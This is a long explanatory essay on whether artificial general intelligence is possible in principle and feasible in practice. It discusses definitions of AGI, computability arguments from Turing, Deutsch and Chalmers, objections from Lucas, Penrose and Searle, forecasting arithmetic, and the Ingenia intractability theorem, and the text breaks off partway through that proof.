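# Artificial general intelligence: possible in principle, feasible in practice, and how experts forecast the gap

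## What "possible in principle" and "feasible in practice" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. A narrow system, such as a chess engine or a spam filter, handles only one task or a small family of tasks. Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, in an article on military technology. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

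Something is possible in principle if the laws of physics permit it, with no limit on time, cost or knowledge. It is feasible in practice if people can achieve it with the knowledge, resources and time they have or will have. People have long disputed whether AGI can be built. Many physicists and philosophers hold that it must be possible, because the brain is a physical system and no law of physics forbids another system that does the same work. Sceptics reply that the laws of physics permit many things that nobody will ever build. Both can be right, because the first claim is about possibility in principle and the second is about feasibility in practice.

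### How the definition sets the bar

Feasibility depends on how much a system must do to qualify as AGI, and published definitions differ widely. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, weights them equally, and scores AI systems with tasks adapted from human ability tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper describes its target as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". A system could score 100% without the specialist knowledge of a surgeon or a tax lawyer, and so fall short of OpenAI's definition.

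A third approach grades systems instead of setting one threshold. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on "levels of AGI", separates generality (how wide a range of tasks a system can do) from performance (how well it does them). A "Competent" AGI does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th percentile. The paper rates the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "Emerging", the lowest grade of AGI. Most older definitions of AGI correspond roughly to the Competent level, while OpenAI's is closer to Exceptional.

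Even a percentile means little unless we know which people the system is being compared with. Morris and colleagues compare it with adults who already have the relevant skill, so for an English writing task they would include only people who read and write English fluently. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Beating the median of that sample at contract law, for example, is much easier than beating the median lawyer.

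Whether AGI already exists depends on which of these definitions is used. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says AGI arrived years earlier, with the first large language models, because his only criterion is generality. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, still doesn't call current systems AGI. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less text.

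*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used several families of definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions that count task performance, but failed under those based on graded levels, psychological test batteries, or how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems might pass more of these tests. Even so, a forecast of "AGI by 2035" means little unless the forecaster states the threshold for AGI.

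### Six senses of "possible"

Even with the threshold for AGI fixed, the word "possible" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists things a person "cannot" do: travel faster than light, get from London to New York in under an hour, and leave a palace whose doors are locked. Each statement can be true for a different reason, the first because of a law of nature, the second because of the state of technology, and the third because of a practical obstacle. "AGI is possible" has at least six readings that differ in this way.

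In the weakest sense, AGI is possible in principle if it is logically consistent, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. This rules out a married bachelor but not a spaceship that travels faster than light, even though such a ship is physically impossible.

A stronger claim is that AGI is physically possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* defines something as physically possible if it is logically consistent with the laws of physics, as a train travelling at 150 miles per hour is. The physicist David Deutsch makes this kind of claim when he says that AGI must be possible.

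A computation that physics allows may still take too long to be practical. A problem is tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow no faster than a polynomial in its size, such as the square or the cube. A van driver looking for the shortest route through 60 towns could visit them in more than 10^81 different orders, and adding one more town multiplies that number by 61. Checking every order would break no physical law, but it would take a computer far longer than the age of the universe.

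A tractable method may exist without anyone knowing it. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a simple rule for perfect play in nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. The player writes the number of matches in each pile in binary, one number under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a lost position. A machine can check this at once, and engineers had built one that did by 1950. Before mathematicians found the rule, nim was as tractable as it is now, but nobody knew how to build that machine. So the claim that people can build AGI with knowledge they can obtain is separate from the claim that a tractable method exists.

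Something people know how to build may still cost too much. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted a special computer with a "chess organ" in place of its arithmetic unit. He expected it to be much faster than a general-purpose machine but set the idea aside because of the cost.

Finally, people may decline to use technology they can afford. Free chess engines beat every human player, but tournament rules forbid players to consult them. Adoption can also be slow. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, according to research reviewed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. Morris and colleagues leave adoption out of their definition of AGI so that a system able to do the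 work qualifies even if law or public opinion keeps it out of the workplace.

"Possible in principle" covers the first two of these claims. "Feasible in practice" also requires that the necessary knowledge be obtainable, the cost affordable, and the method fast enough to finish in time. Tractability is only a rough guide to whether a method is fast enough, because an exponential-time method can be quick on small problems and a polynomial-time method can be far too slow on large ones.

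### Chess: an infeasible route to a feasible goal

A machine could, in principle, play chess perfectly. Chess involves no chance, both players can see the whole position, and the rules guarantee that every game ends. Game theory therefore implies that every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with best play on both sides. To find the best move, the machine would list every legal move, every reply, every reply to that, and so on until each line of play ends, then work backwards from the results.

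Shannon calculated how long a computer would take to play perfect chess by searching every line of play. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. Over a game of 40 moves, that makes 10^120 lines of play. At one line per microsecond, the first move would take around 10^106 years (Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is true but a large understatement). He also dismissed using a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, which would need about 10^43 entries.

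Shannon changed the goal from perfect play to skilful play, "perhaps comparable to that of a good human player", and proposed a method that needs less computation. The machine looks only a few moves ahead and gives each resulting position an approximate score, mostly by counting pieces: nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, and one for a pawn. It assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the machine, so it chooses the move with the highest-scoring worst outcome. If the worst outcomes of three moves score +1, −7 and −6, it plays the first.

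*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) distinguishes three routes by which chess programs have since reached grandmaster strength. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Stockfish both refine Shannon's approach. They skip any line that cannot affect the choice of move, so once they find one reply that refutes a move, they need not examine the others. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide a much more selective search. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 on a list of computer engines, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, was rated 3444.

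The third route drops explicit search during play. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network on 10 million human games in which Stockfish had scored every legal move, about 15 billion scores in all. During a game, the network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the highest. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. Memorization cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network still depends on search indirectly, because it learned from an engine that searches. It was also weaker than that engine. In a tournament among programs, it rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied the scores rated 2711.

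None of these programs plays perfect chess, as far as anyone can tell. The best engines still get stronger with each season of computer competition, which *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites as a reason to doubt that they are near optimal play. Perfect chess by exhaustive search remains as infeasible as it was in 1950, but programs reached superhuman strength without it.

Someone who argues that AGI is infeasible because one method would require too many resources has to show that every other method meets the same obstacle. The success of chess engines is evidence that clever methods can get around a hopeless calculation, but it is only limited evidence that AGI is feasible. Shannon chose chess partly because its moves and aim are sharply defined, and much of human thinking has neither feature. Whether clever methods can do the same for cognition in general is a separate empirical question.

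### From possibility to a date

A forecast has to combine doubt about whether AGI is feasible with doubt about when. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

**P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI can ever be built) × P(built by t, given that it can be)**

P stands for probability. The formula holds because people can build AGI by a given year only if they can build it at all. The first factor requires more than physical possibility, because people must also be able to obtain the knowledge and meet the cost at some point. The second factor depends on everything that affects the pace, including money, research progress, and any decision to stop.

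Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that people can ever build AGI, and a 50% chance that they will do so by 2045 if they can. Her forecast for AGI by 2045 is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 45%. If an argument made her certain that people can build AGI, her forecast would rise to only 50%. If she instead lost confidence in the pace of research and cut the 50% to 20%, her forecast would fall to 18%. Arguments about possibility matter far more to someone who starts out doubtful, because a person who gives only a 10% chance that people can ever build AGI cannot forecast more than 10% for any year, however fast research moves.

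An individual forecaster usually reports a median year, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. For the forecaster above, the second factor must reach about 56% before her overall probability reaches 50%. If her first factor were 60%, the second would have to reach 83%. If her first factor were below 50%, her overall probability could never reach 50%, so she would have no median year.

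A group's median forecast is the middle answer when the forecasts are put in order. Suppose five people answer 2032, 2038, 2045, "never" and "never". The median is 2045, because "never" counts as later than any date. An analyst who discards the two "never" answers gets 2038 instead, which is the median only for the people who gave a date. The average of all five answers can't be calculated, because "never" is not a number. If a third person changed their answer to "never", the median would also be "never".

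Discarding those answers means reporting a conditional forecast, which assumes that some other event happens. Such forecasts are useful if readers remember the condition. For example, a forecaster might give AGI by 2040 a 60% chance if governments do not ban the research and a 10% chance if they do. If the chance of a ban is 20%, the unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. Quoting the 60% without its condition would therefore overstate how likely the forecaster thinks AGI by 2040 is.

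Two people can therefore agree completely about the physics and still differ by decades on the date. If both give the first factor 95%, but one puts the chance of success by 2035 at 60% and the other at 10%, their forecasts for that year are 57% and 9.5%. Some disagreements disappear once the forecasters compare what they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be correct. Other disagreements remain, and people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how long AGI will take.

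## The argument from physics

The human brain already does the work that an AGI would have to do. That makes it an existence proof, a demonstration that something is possible by pointing to a case. By itself, though, the brain shows only that living tissue can think. To get from tissue to machines, people who hold that AGI is possible rely on a claim about what computers can simulate. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

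1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Everything the brain does follows the laws of physics.
3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
4. So some program, running on a universal computer with enough time and memory, does what the brain does.

A universal computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given the right program. An ordinary laptop comes close, except that its memory is limited and it will eventually break. If AGI means matching people's performance on cognitive tasks, a program that does what the brain does is an AGI.

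Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to either reject a premise or define AGI by something other than performance. Few scientists doubt that the brain is finite and physical. The premise about simulation needs more explanation because it is a claim about all of physics as well as computers.

### Turing's thesis and Deutsch's principle

Until the 1930s, mathematicians had no exact definition of an algorithm, a procedure that someone can follow step by step without using judgement. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed one based on an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite list of rules. He showed that one such machine, the universal Turing machine, can do the work of all the others if its tape holds the right program. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church conjectured that this machine can compute everything that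 people would naturally regard as computable. Nobody can prove this conjecture, known as the Church-Turing thesis, in the ordinary way, because it equates an informal idea with an exact one. Turing called the arguments for it "fundamentally, appeals to intuition" (quoted in Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*).

There are problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is determining, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of another program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

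The thesis covers only procedures that follow explicit rules, which leaves a gap in the argument about the brain, since a brain might do something that no such procedure can. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, tried to close the gap by turning the thesis into a statement about physics. He proposed to count a function as computable if a real physical system could compute it. His principle, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system.

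Deutsch defined two of these terms exactly. A computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes the two indistinguishable from outside, so that experimenters who prepare both in equivalent ways get the same results with the same probabilities, whatever they measure. A computer works by finite means if, at each step, only a finite part of it changes, the change depends only on the state of a finite part, and the rule for the change has a finite description.

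Turing's machine fails this test in classical (Newtonian) physics. A classical object can be at any point along a line, and no list, even an infinite one, can include every point. Programs and their inputs are finite strings of symbols, which can be listed, so most of the object's exact states have no description that a Turing machine could start from. The machine can only approximate the object, though as closely as anyone likes.

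But classical physics is false, so Deutsch turned to quantum theory. He described a universal quantum computer, with a finite processor and unlimited memory, and argued that it could perfectly simulate every real finite system, given the forces then known to physics. It could also simulate idealised, isolated systems at absolute zero to any desired accuracy, though never perfectly. A quantum computer can perform some tasks much faster than an ordinary one, but it computes the same functions on whole numbers as Turing's machine. So even if the brain used quantum computation, an ordinary computer could in principle do everything the brain does, given enough time.

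### Why the principle is a conjecture

Logic does not guarantee the principle. Deutsch pointed out that one could consistently imagine a physical device that decides, within a fixed time, whether any given program will stop. Physicists could test a theory that predicted such a device by running programs on an ordinary computer. If a program stopped after the device had indicated that it never would, the theory would be wrong. Whether nature contains anything of this kind is an empirical question. That calculators can add is also an empirical fact, because it depends on the laws of physics, which happen to allow machines whose behaviour matches arithmetic.

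An experiment could not settle the matter directly either. To show that some system was a counterexample, experimenters would have to rule out every program that might simulate it, and there are infinitely many. Deutsch compared his principle with the third law of thermodynamics, by which no finite process can cool an object to absolute zero. Measurement could not refute that law outright, because no thermometer can distinguish absolute zero from a temperature very slightly above it. Physicists test such principles through more specific theories, and they reject a principle if it contradicts a theory that has passed its own tests.

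Deutsch later described his result more strongly in his essay "Creative blocks", writing that the universality of computation "remained a guess until the 1980s, when I proved it" (quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*). The two accounts are compatible if the proof is conditional on quantum theory being true and the forces in nature being of the kinds physicists know. Under those conditions, a universal quantum computer can do the simulating, but the proof cannot show that quantum theory holds everywhere.

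The version of the principle in the Scientific American article demands less accuracy, requiring simulation only to any desired degree of approximation, but it also requires that a quantum computer can do the simulation efficiently. According to the article, nobody had derived even that version from the laws of physics at the time. The physicist John Preskill and his collaborators had shown how a quantum computer could efficiently simulate several simple quantum field theories, which are prototypes of the Standard Model of particle physics, but they had not yet done this for the Standard Model itself. General relativity was less clear, because it allows singularities, where space-time breaks down. Physicists also lacked a theory joining gravity with quantum mechanics, so they couldn't tell whether a computer could simulate the evaporation of a black hole.

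These gaps matter less when the principle is applied only to the brain. A brain works by chemistry and electricity at body temperature, and physicists have well-tested theories of matter under those conditions. The argument for AGI therefore needs only the narrower premise that a universal computer can simulate the matter in a brain closely enough. A physicist could accept this premise and still doubt that any computer could simulate a black hole.

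"Closely enough" is also a modest standard. Random molecular motion disturbs every brain cell, so a brain that started the same day twice would not go through it in exactly the same way. A simulation would still be intelligent if its behaviour drifted from the original person's but stayed within the range of what such a person might do. Similarly, a weather model can produce realistic storms long after it has stopped predicting the actual ones.

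### Three versions of the case

The shortest well-known version is one sentence in *Stephen Hawking*, a 2014 article in The Independent by Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They observed that "there is no physical law precluding particles from being organised" to compute better than the particles in human brains do. The sentence is part of a warning about the risks of AI, and they did not develop it into an argument.

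Their claim does not depend on simulation. It concerns arrangements of matter in general, so it would still hold if brains turned out to do something no Turing machine can do. It also goes further than the argument from simulation, which at best shows that a machine could equal the brain it copies. But the absence of a physical law forbidding AGI is weak grounds for expecting anyone to build it. Deutsch connects the two with a principle that the psychologist Steven Pinker summarised in a recorded conversation with him: every problem is solvable, given the right knowledge, unless the solution would violate a law of nature. Walker published the transcript as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. If Deutsch is right, the feasibility of AGI depends on how hard the right knowledge is to get.

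Deutsch makes a stronger claim in "Creative blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, concluding that AGI "must be possible". He reasons that a program on a general-purpose computer can in principle emulate, to any level of detail, everything that the laws of physics require objects to do. He made the same argument to Pinker, saying that some program must meet the criteria for AGI because a universal machine can perform any computation that any physical object can perform. He added that no program could be more than an AGI, because nothing can exceed the range of a universal Turing machine. That conflicts with the spirit of the Hawking article, though not necessarily its wording. A machine could compute the same functions as a person but a million times faster, and most people would call that more advanced.

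In the same essay, Deutsch, who thinks AGI is possible, wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that in 2012 nobody was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He thought the obstacle was philosophical. In his view, people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations, by guessing at them and then criticising the guesses, and researchers could not program this ability because they did not understand it. The LessWrong post that quotes the essay objects that probabilistic models, including some neural networks, had been an important advance.

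Deutsch also thought the answer might be short. He argued that because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information needed must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and that perhaps a single idea was missing. This is a weak guide to how much work is left, because those differences act on an ape brain that had already evolved vision, memory and control of movement. Engineers starting from nothing may need much of that too.

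The philosopher David Chalmers tried to get from possibility to a prediction. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and gives two arguments that people will build one. His emulation argument resembles the argument from physics but adds a claim about human ability:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
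3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Emulating the brain here means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, which he calls conservative compared with the decades that many enthusiasts predicted. Defeaters are things that stop intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems: a disaster such as nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent the research.

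The claim that people will be able to emulate the brain needs two kinds of support. Chalmers cites the simulability of microscopic physical processes, which bears on whether emulation is possible in principle. He also cites the steady growth in people's understanding of biological machines and in their ability to simulate them. Only this growth bears on how long emulation will take, and no law of physics guarantees that it will continue.

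Cost is a further difficulty for the argument. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as an unfavourable circumstance, and so a defeater, or as a sign that people never had the capacity. Suppose that emulating a brain would cost more than the whole world produces. If that is a defeater, the argument remains sound even though nobody ever builds the machine. If it means people lack the capacity, the premise about human ability is false. There is no AI in either case, so a reader who wants to know whether to expect it has to consider the cost separately.

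Chalmers's evolutionary argument does not rely on brain simulation. It holds that evolution produced human-level intelligence, that if evolution could do this then people can too before long, and that, absent defeaters, there will therefore be AI before long. On this view, designers should be much faster than evolution because they have foresight and understand what they are making, while evolution had neither advantage. An opponent might reply that evolution needed an enormously complicated history or enormous luck. Chalmers responds by building the denial of this into the premise, which becomes the claim that evolution produced intelligence mechanically and without a miracle. He finds this plausible, and few biologists would disagree about the mechanism.

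It is harder to rule out that human intelligence evolved by luck. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, so people would see that it had evolved on their own planet even if this had happened on only one planet in a trillion. The evolutionary argument therefore gives good evidence that an unguided process can produce intelligence, but much weaker evidence about how long a guided process would take.

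Chalmers's forecast was more cautious than a reader of his arguments might expect. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by about 2040, but he put the probability of it before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". He thought the main bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He wrote that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. Many of the failed predictions had been reasonable when people made them, he added, but the failures were still a reason to revise one's beliefs.

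### Objections to the premises

The oldest objection is that the brain is not purely physical, or that something non-physical influences it. Chalmers takes this more seriously than most defenders of AGI because he has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, the view that conscious experience is something beyond physical processes. That view alone does not undermine the argument, since a machine could still reproduce the brain's behaviour if experience merely accompanies what the brain does. The objection works only if a non-physical mind changes what the brain does in ways that nobody could emulate or create artificially. Chalmers sees little evidence for this stronger dualism, though he does not call the matter entirely settled.

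In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas raised a more technical challenge, based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, a sentence G that is true but that the system cannot prove. In effect, G states that the system cannot prove G. Lucas reasoned that any machine for doing mathematics corresponds to such a system and therefore can't prove its own G, whereas a human mathematician can see that G is true. He concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

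The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's theorem guarantees that G is true only if the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. The mathematician has no general way to check the consistency of a system complicated enough to describe a human mind. She can be certain only of the statement "if this system is consistent, then G is true", which the system can prove too. Real mathematicians also make mistakes and sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, so a program that imitated one would not need to be consistent.

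Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, developed Lucas's argument and proposed that the brain is a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Standard quantum computation would not be enough, since it computes nothing that a Turing machine can't, so Penrose relies on a future theory that would unite quantum mechanics with gravity. Deutsch replied in "Creative blocks" that he and most researchers in quantum computation find such ideas implausible as an explanation of what is special about the brain, though the essay did not give their reasons.

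Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right and the brain exploits exotic physics, engineers could in principle build a device that exploits it too, because nothing in the case for AGI requires the artificial system to be a conventional computer. Deutsch had made the general point in 1985 that if a physical system's behaviour depended on a function that no Turing machine can compute, people could in principle use that system to compute the function. Chalmers answers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in the same way. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by manipulating symbols according to rules, but allowed that it might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units, which engineers can build.

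The reply keeps AGI possible but weakens the conclusion, from the claim that some program does what the brain does to the claim that some machine does. The difference would matter enormously for feasibility, because the AI industry runs programs on conventional chips. If Penrose were right, no amount of work on those programs would produce everything a brain can do. However, the evidence for his view is slight. Nobody has identified a task that people perform reliably and that a Turing machine cannot perform in principle.

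Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith dispute the premise about simulation on different grounds, arguing that nobody can write an adequate mathematical model of a system as complex as the brain.

Other critics accept that a computer could simulate a brain but deny that the simulation would think, just as a simulated rainstorm would not make anyone wet. The philosopher John Searle argued for this view in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the characters that people pass in. His replies are so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it only handles symbols according to rules.

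As an objection to AGI, this fails if AGI means performance. The people outside the room receive correct Chinese replies whether or not anyone inside understands them. And although simulated rain is not wet, a simulated calculator really does give the right sum. Chalmers accordingly sets Searle's objection aside by stipulating that intelligence, for the purposes of his argument, consists wholly in behaviour and dispositions to behave. Systems that produced apparently superintelligent results would transform the world, he notes, whether or not they were conscious. (He also believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the important inner aspects of a mind, but he doesn't need that claim here.)

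Chalmers treats an objection from the philosopher Ned Block in the same way. Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic stored list. Most people would hesitate to call this machine intelligent, but it would count as intelligent under a purely behavioural definition. The objection does not matter in practice, because such a list would be far too large to build, like the dictionary of chess positions that Shannon dismissed.

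Searle also objected that people have always compared the mind to the latest technology, including steam engines and telegraph systems, and that the computer is just the newest metaphor. Deutsch answered in "Creative blocks" that this is not a metaphor, because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. This reply is fair if the claim is about what a computer can simulate. It does not establish that the mind literally is a program, a further claim that Deutsch also holds.

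Deutsch told Pinker that AGIs would have subjective sensations, because the brain contains nothing but computation, and that they would be people with rights. Pinker objected that a system might have general problem-solving power with "no one home". Their disagreement matters a great deal for how people ought to treat such machines, but not for whether the machines can do the work.

### What follows for feasibility

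If the premises are true, a suitable program exists, but nobody knows what it is, just as a perfect strategy for chess exists but is unknown. Finding the program by blind search would be hopeless because there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible strings of only 1,000 bits, and a program that did what a brain does would surely be much longer. Copying a brain avoids the search but requires knowing how the brain's parts connect and how each of them behaves. The argument also doesn't show how much computation such a copy would need, which other researchers have tried to estimate from the brain itself.

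In the dialogue that Walker published, Pinker said that a universal Turing machine that could converse in any language, solve physics problems and change a baby is theoretically possible, given unlimited time and computing power, but that no engineering company would get to AGI that way. Deutsch agreed. He said that people can program a universal machine to do anything a computer can do, but that it has almost no knowledge built in. Once computers are large enough, he argued, the real problem is to create the knowledge needed to write the program.

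The argument therefore has a limited effect on forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that physics allows an AGI, and a 90% chance that, if it does, people will eventually have the knowledge and money to build one. Her probability that people will ever be able to build an AGI is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If she fully accepts the argument from physics, that probability rises to 90%, but her doubts about the date stay the same. The argument doesn't change the forecast of anyone who already accepted that physics allows an AGI, as most people who make such forecasts probably do.

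Deutsch is certain that physics allows AGI, but he has expected a long wait for as long as he has written about it. In a Cambridge talk, summarised by Siskin in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he called AGI inevitable but very hard, saw no sign that it was imminent, and held that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He told Pinker much the same, but added that he would not want to give up ChatGPT. In a December 2025 interview, published in The Spectator Australia as *David Deutsch* (2025), he said that the AI community was "nowhere near" achieving AGI and that existing large language models were not the way to achieve it.

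That interview came about nine months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Deutsch has remained interested in the limits of language models, and the University of Oxford's discussion programme *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* lists a session with him on 30 July 2026 titled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence". When Google DeepMind launched an institute in September 2026 to study what comes after AGI, the company said, in contrast to Deutsch, that AGI was close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

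Part of this disagreement is about what counts as AGI. If AGI is defined by performance, it is hard to maintain that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI, since GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues assembled. But Deutsch thinks a general intelligence chooses its own problems and creates explanations, and that a system could improve at every task people set it without getting any closer to doing so.

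Deutsch does accept that evidence could change his mind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, solved the problem of quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

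## Attempts to prove that AGI cannot be built

Some sceptics accept that physics allows AGI but argue that no human project could produce it. If the sceptics are right, the chance that people will build AGI by any given date is close to zero, however much money they spend.

Turing described a related difficulty in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. An observer who collected a reply every two seconds for a thousand years, the period Turing considered reasonable, would see about 16 billion replies, covering fewer than two in every million possible inputs.

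Later writers call this Turing's wager and take it to imply that nobody will work out a detailed model of a brain by watching what it does, since a brain is far more complicated than Turing's program. Turing used it to answer people who said that humans cannot be machines, not to argue against AI. They claimed that no complete set of rules governs what humans do, and he replied that such rules could exist without anyone being able to find them. In the same paper he suggested building a simple machine and educating it like a child, which would not require a model of an adult brain.

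### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that it is intractable for engineers to produce a human-like program from examples of human behaviour. They accept that such a program exists, because they regard human thought as a form of computation. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and deny that the program's existence makes AGI feasible, let alone inevitable.

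They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation *s* and something that a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that satisfies this condition:

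**Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)**

Pr is the probability over situations drawn from D, the distribution that supplies the examples. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might display in situation *s*, so random guessing succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. A has to beat guessing by a margin of ε(n), where *n* is the length of a situation's description in bits. The engineer's method only has to produce such a program with a probability of at least δ(n). Both ε and δ must be "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed power *d* they are at least 1/n^d once *n* is large.

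This is a very low bar. Suppose a situation takes 100 bits to describe, people might display a quarter of all possible behaviours in it, and ε and δ both equal 1/n². Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The engineer needs a program that is right 25.01% of the time, and her method needs to find one only once in 10,000 attempts.

The "Ingenia theorem" states that even this task is intractable. Its proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved NP-hard in 2022. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for solving NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

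In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives samples that each pair a string of *n* bits, *x*, with a single bit, *y*. The solver also receives a size limit *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of size at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* perfectly.
- No program of size at most *k* predicts *y* with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

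If *c* is 1/2 and *n* is 10,000, the advantage over a coin toss in the second case is at most 1/2^100, or less than one in 10^30. The solver has to tell this case from the one where perfect prediction is possible, which can be hard because data can look like coin tosses even when a short program produced them.

To prove the theorem, van Rooij and colleagues suppose that a fast method M for AI-by-Learning exists, and show how to use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

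1. Give M the samples of *x* and *y* as if they were situations and behaviours, with K equal to *k*.
2. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M must sometimes return a program that beats guessing. Even if M succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 50,000 runs. If no useful program exists, M cannot return one. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with *n*, so the whole procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If, as is usually assumed, no fast solution exists, then M cannot exist either.

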